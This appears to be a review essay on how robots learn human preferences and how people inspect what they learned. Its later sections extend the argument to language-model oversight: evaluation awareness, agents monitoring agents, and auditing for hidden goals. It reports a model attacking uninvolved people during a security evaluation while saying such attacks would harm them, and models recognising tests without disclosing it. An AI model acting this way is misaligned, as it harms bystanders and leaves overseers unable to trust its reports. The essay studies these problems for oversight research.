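The online ratings could not have shown whether people can spot a robot's mistakes, because participants judged whether the robot was sure about the ball, not whether it was right. A robot that was sure it should steer into the ball could have received the top rating. The first in-person experiment came closer because people watched the learned motion and said whether it matched what they wanted. But Habibian and colleagues used those answers to judge the robot's learning. To judge people's ability to spot mistakes,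 they would have needed to know independently which robots had learned the wrong thing.

The chair display could have shown a green ball in the wrong place if the robot was confident but wrong. The published results don't separate corrections at green points from corrections at red ones, so it is unclear whether people caught such mistakes or took green to mean correct.

A revealing question could expose the red-cup error, just as it could expose plates carried at the wrong height. If the robot were still unsure about the shelf, a good revealing question would show two motions that both pick up the red cup but put it on different shelves. The teacher could see that the cup is wrong and that the robot is no longer asking about it. The sleeve, by contrast, would direct the teacher's attention to the shelf.

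This works only if the teacher recognizes the mistake as something the robot has learned. They might assume that the robot is still experimenting and just pick the better shelf, which would not correct its choice of cup. The mistake also has to be visible in the scene. If the robot has learned "the cup on the left" and the blue cup is on the left in every question, both motions will look correct until somebody rearranges the cups.

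Habibian and colleagues' cup task could test this with a small change. The experimenters would make the robot confidently learn the wrong cup, instead of stopping it from learning the cup, then ask people whether it had understood them and whether they would deploy it. Some participants would need to teach a robot that had learned correctly, to show how often people raise false alarms. Others could watch a playback of the learned motion, to show whether revealing questions help people notice errors they would miss in a plain demonstration.

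## Independent tests and the debate over human oversight of learned objectives

Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) conducted the follow-up study closest to Habibian's work, *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, and they call the dish-stacking paper the nearest work to their own. In their version, the teacher rather than the robot chooses which motions to compare, and the robot corrects the teacher's outdated idea of what the robot knows.

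### Letting the teacher choose the comparison

Suppose the robot starts with every height from 0 to 1 equally likely to be the best for carrying plates. The teacher wants 0.2 and always chooses the closer of two heights. The robot's best two-way question compares two heights equally far from the middle, such as 0.4 and 0.6. Either answer rules out half the range, which gives the robot one bit of information.

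The robot could ask about 0.2 and 0.3 instead. If the teacher picks 0.2, the best height must be below 0.25, and the answer is worth two bits. But the robot sees only a one-in-four chance of that answer, and the other is worth just 0.42 bits, so the average is 0.81. In general, if one answer has probability m, the expected information is

H(m) = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

This is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when m is one half. The limit holds for any rule a robot uses to pick two-way questions, including Habibian's. It doesn't apply to a teacher, who already knows the answer and can show the robot that 0.2 beats 0.3.

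To use this advantage, the teacher has to know what the robot has already learned. Mirenzi and Admoni imagine a household robot that several family members teach over a week. If one of them has already taught it to keep plates below 0.25, a second person who makes the same comparison teaches it nothing new. Mirenzi and Admoni call this mismatch teacher-model drift.

The robot reduces drift by showing the teacher an "understanding statement", a pair of arrangements or motions with the better one marked, to indicate that it already has this preference. The simplest kind summarises the robot's average belief. For the targeted kind, the robot estimates what the teacher thinks it knows, then picks the statement that would correct the most in that estimate from those that fit its own belief.

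In the simulations, four teachers took turns teaching the robot rewards with 10 to 30 features, with two rounds per turn. Mirenzi and Admoni counted the rounds until the reward weights the robot still considered possible scored an average of 0.8 for how well they matched the true weights, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Who chose the comparisons | Rounds per feature | Rounds for 20 features |
|---|---|---|
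| The robot | 1.6 | 32 |
| Teachers who always knew the robot's belief | 0.8 | 16 |
| Teachers who heard nothing from the robot | 1.1 | 22 |
| Teachers who got targeted statements | 0.95 | 19 |

Targeted statements recovered about half of the loss caused by drift. Plain summaries helped with 10 features, but with 20 or more they did no better than saying nothing. A summary mainly rules out beliefs far from the robot's average, which a roughly up-to-date teacher has already ruled out. The simulation somewhat overstates the benefit of targeted statements, because it gave the robot an exactly correct estimate of each teacher's beliefs.

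Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants alternated with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. With targeted statements, the robot's final belief was closer to the true reward than with no statements (effect size 0.30) or with plain summaries (0.24), though both effects are small. The co-teacher taught half of the rounds and always knew what the robot believed, so the final alignment reflects its teaching as well as the participants'. Participants removed more regret in their own rounds with targeted statements than with no statements, but not significantly more than with summaries (p = .476).

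The study also included blocks in which the robot chose the questions, but the paper doesn't analyse them. The evidence that teachers do better by choosing the comparisons themselves therefore comes from simulated teachers.

This evidence suggests that what a robot should disclose depends on what its teacher already believes. Habibian's formula updates its estimate of the teacher's belief only from the robot's own recent questions, so it would not account for anything another family member had taught the robot earlier.

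### What people infer, and what helps them teach

Understanding statements come from research using a card game. In *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025), Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni proposed a learner that models its teacher's mistaken beliefs about it and words its feedback to correct them. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), they tested a version with 30 people, who taught an on-screen learner a sorting rule by placing cards in two bins.

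An ordinary learner reported its own state, such as being unsure whether the rule was about colour. The correcting learner also looked for signs that the teacher was playing only cards that resembled the rule and neglecting cards that would eliminate alternatives. It would then say that the teacher seemed to mean shape, but that fill was still possible. To make the comparison fair, Callaghan and colleagues let both learners make two statements at a time.

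People chose significantly more informative cards after two-part feedback from the correcting learner than after two statements from the ordinary one. They also rated the correcting learner's feedback as more useful. But they were no more confident that they understood what it had learned, and the number of needless cards they played once it had learned the rule did not differ significantly. The study therefore supports Habibian's claim about better teaching, but not the claim about judging readiness.

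In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked what people infer when they just watch a robot learn. They interviewed nine people, then collected 816 written responses from another 34, who watched clips of a cleaning robot and of an arm pushing a box of medicine. Observers' estimates of the robots' progress rose as the robots improved, and observers readily credited the robots with goals, knowledge and deliberate strategies. In the interviews, observers inferred that an agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward didn't include safety.

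This matters for Habibian's argument because a teacher who believes a robot already values safety has little reason to teach safety. It also suggests that people read much more into a motion than the averages and spreads that his formula uses. But nobody taught a robot in the study, so the study can't show how much harm such mistakes do.

### How teaching produces the wrong reward

The robot can misread the teacher too. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot to carry coffee who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot may conclude that the laptop doesn't matter. In their model, the probability of a demonstration is

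P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ fᵢ(ξ))

where θᵢ is the weight on feature i and βᵢ is how consistently the teacher attended to it. Only the product of the two affects the demonstrations. If the product is near zero, either the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or they weren't paying attention to it, and the robot can't tell which.

Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. It names the one it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. The researchers tested this kind of request on twelve people with a real robot arm, and compared it with a request that gave no guidance and one in which the robot first performed what it had learned. They designed the study so that the robot always named the correct feature.

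The new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale when they came after the explanation, but made it worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's performance. Most of the difference came from how the robot used the data. Once it had named the laptop, it could assume people were now attending to the laptop and weight their demonstrations accordingly. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

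People who only watched the robot perform often misidentified what it had failed to learn. This suggests that a playback would not do as well as Habibian's questions, at least when the teacher has to find a gap in the robot's learning. A pair of motions can show both what the robot will do and what it is unsure about, while a single motion shows only what it will do.

Comparisons can also produce a wrong reward. Suppose that in every pair, the motion that stays farther from the laptop is also the slower one. The teacher's answers then fit a reward for distance and a reward for slowness equally well. More pairs of the same kind won't separate the two, and neither will checking the reward against answers held back from training. The mistake shows up only when the robot finds a slow path right beside the laptop. A language model could go wrong in the same way if the answers people prefer are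 usually both more accurate and longer, and training rewards the length.

This is the main reason to inspect a learned objective before deployment instead of just measuring how well it predicts people's choices. Merker and colleagues call such rewards "misaligned", but neither they nor Habibian extend the argument to human oversight of language models. The argument would carry over only if what the system shows matches what it will act on, and the person shares the terms in which it is shown and can judge it without trusting it too much.

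### Does the system show what it will act on?

Habibian's question-asking robots reveal the preferences they act on almost by construction, because the program computes its questions from the same distribution that it uses to choose actions. That distribution may be wrong, but the robot does not act on a separate set of preferences.

A robot's signals can convince people that it is learning when it isn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot learned nothing from its teacher, but scripted movements and gaze made it look responsive. People exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing for a robot whose behaviour never changed. Designers can avoid this by generating the signal from the learned model, as Habibian and his co-authors do.

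That remedy isn't available when a language model describes itself in words. The description is itself an output shaped by training, and it may not reflect what produces the rest of the model's behaviour. For example, in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. An overseer who relied on those answers would have been badly mistaken about what the model would do.

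Observing a model's behaviour avoids the problem of relying on its description of itself, but a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, and it may not disclose that suspicion. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion, so these figures alone don't show that the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested. More worryingly, cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's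 behaviour, or even in which direction. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless during evaluation and act differently afterwards.

The best reply is to examine the model's internals, which doesn't depend on its honesty. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that simple classifiers reading the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could distinguish test prompts from real use. Jordan Taylor, a researcher on the Mythos 5 investigation, writes in a personal capacity that auditors can usually find hidden goals that researchers have planted, provided the model is aware of them. Taylor expects this to become harder as models improve, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are already weakening. Examining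 internals is promising, but detecting that a model suspects a test is far easier than identifying its goals. For language models, then, the condition fails for self-reports and holds only in part for the other methods.

### Do the person and the system share the same features?

Mirenzi and Admoni assume that teacher and robot describe the world with the same features. Merker and colleagues start from a list of candidate features, and in simulation they used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, such as the distance to a fork. If a list leaves out something the teacher cares about, like the noise the arm makes, the robot can't report doubt about it and will seem sure of everything.

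Habibian's approach has an advantage here over a sentence or an inflatable sleeve. A question shows whole motions, so a teacher can notice the noise even though the robot has no feature for it. The teacher would still need a way to tell the robot about the noise, which they can't do by choosing between two equally noisy motions.

With language models, even identifying the features is harder. In the usual method of training on human preferences, developers first train a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices to score answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model responds to patterns that nobody chose or named. The language model has learned behaviour that scored well in training, but it doesn't necessarily pursue a high score, so inspecting either model may miss problems in the other.

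Revealing questions would transfer fairly well to the reward model. A developer could show people pairs of answers that differ mainly in length or flattery, tell them which answer the model scores higher, and ask whether they agree. This would expose a preference for length without requiring anyone to interpret the network. Finding the right pairs is difficult, since the developer must already suspect that preference or have a search method that can detect it.

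The same idea works poorly for the language model itself. Habibian's robot samples possible weights from its belief and shows how its best motion would differ with each. A language model has no such distribution over what people might want. A developer can sample several answers to the same prompt, but they may differ only because the model chooses words randomly.

### Can people judge what they see?

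Even in simple tasks, where a person can easily see that an arm is carrying a plate too high, people are poor judges of how well they understand the robot. In Callaghan and colleagues' experiment, people taught better but did not become more confident. People in the studies that Dallas and colleagues reviewed made the opposite mistake, believing that a robot was learning when it wasn't. A questionnaire about trust or clarity would not have revealed either problem.

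People differ in what information they can use, so giving them more doesn't always help. Of the twelve participants in Merker and colleagues' study, five preferred the explanation, five preferred to watch the robot perform and two preferred no guidance. Those who preferred watching said it gave them something concrete to fix. A robot could easily offer both.

For language models, the main difficulty is scale. They now work as agents on long tasks, and few people could check every step even if the record were complete and faithful. According to AISI, it is typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. This makes the volume manageable, but people then have to trust the monitor, which raises the same doubts about whether its reports are faithful and whether it shares terms with the people reading them.

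Over-trust is easier to measure if the experimenter knows what is wrong with the system. AI safety researchers have begun to work this way. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on language models with hidden behaviours, much as the modified cup task would test teachers on robots that had confidently learned the wrong cup.
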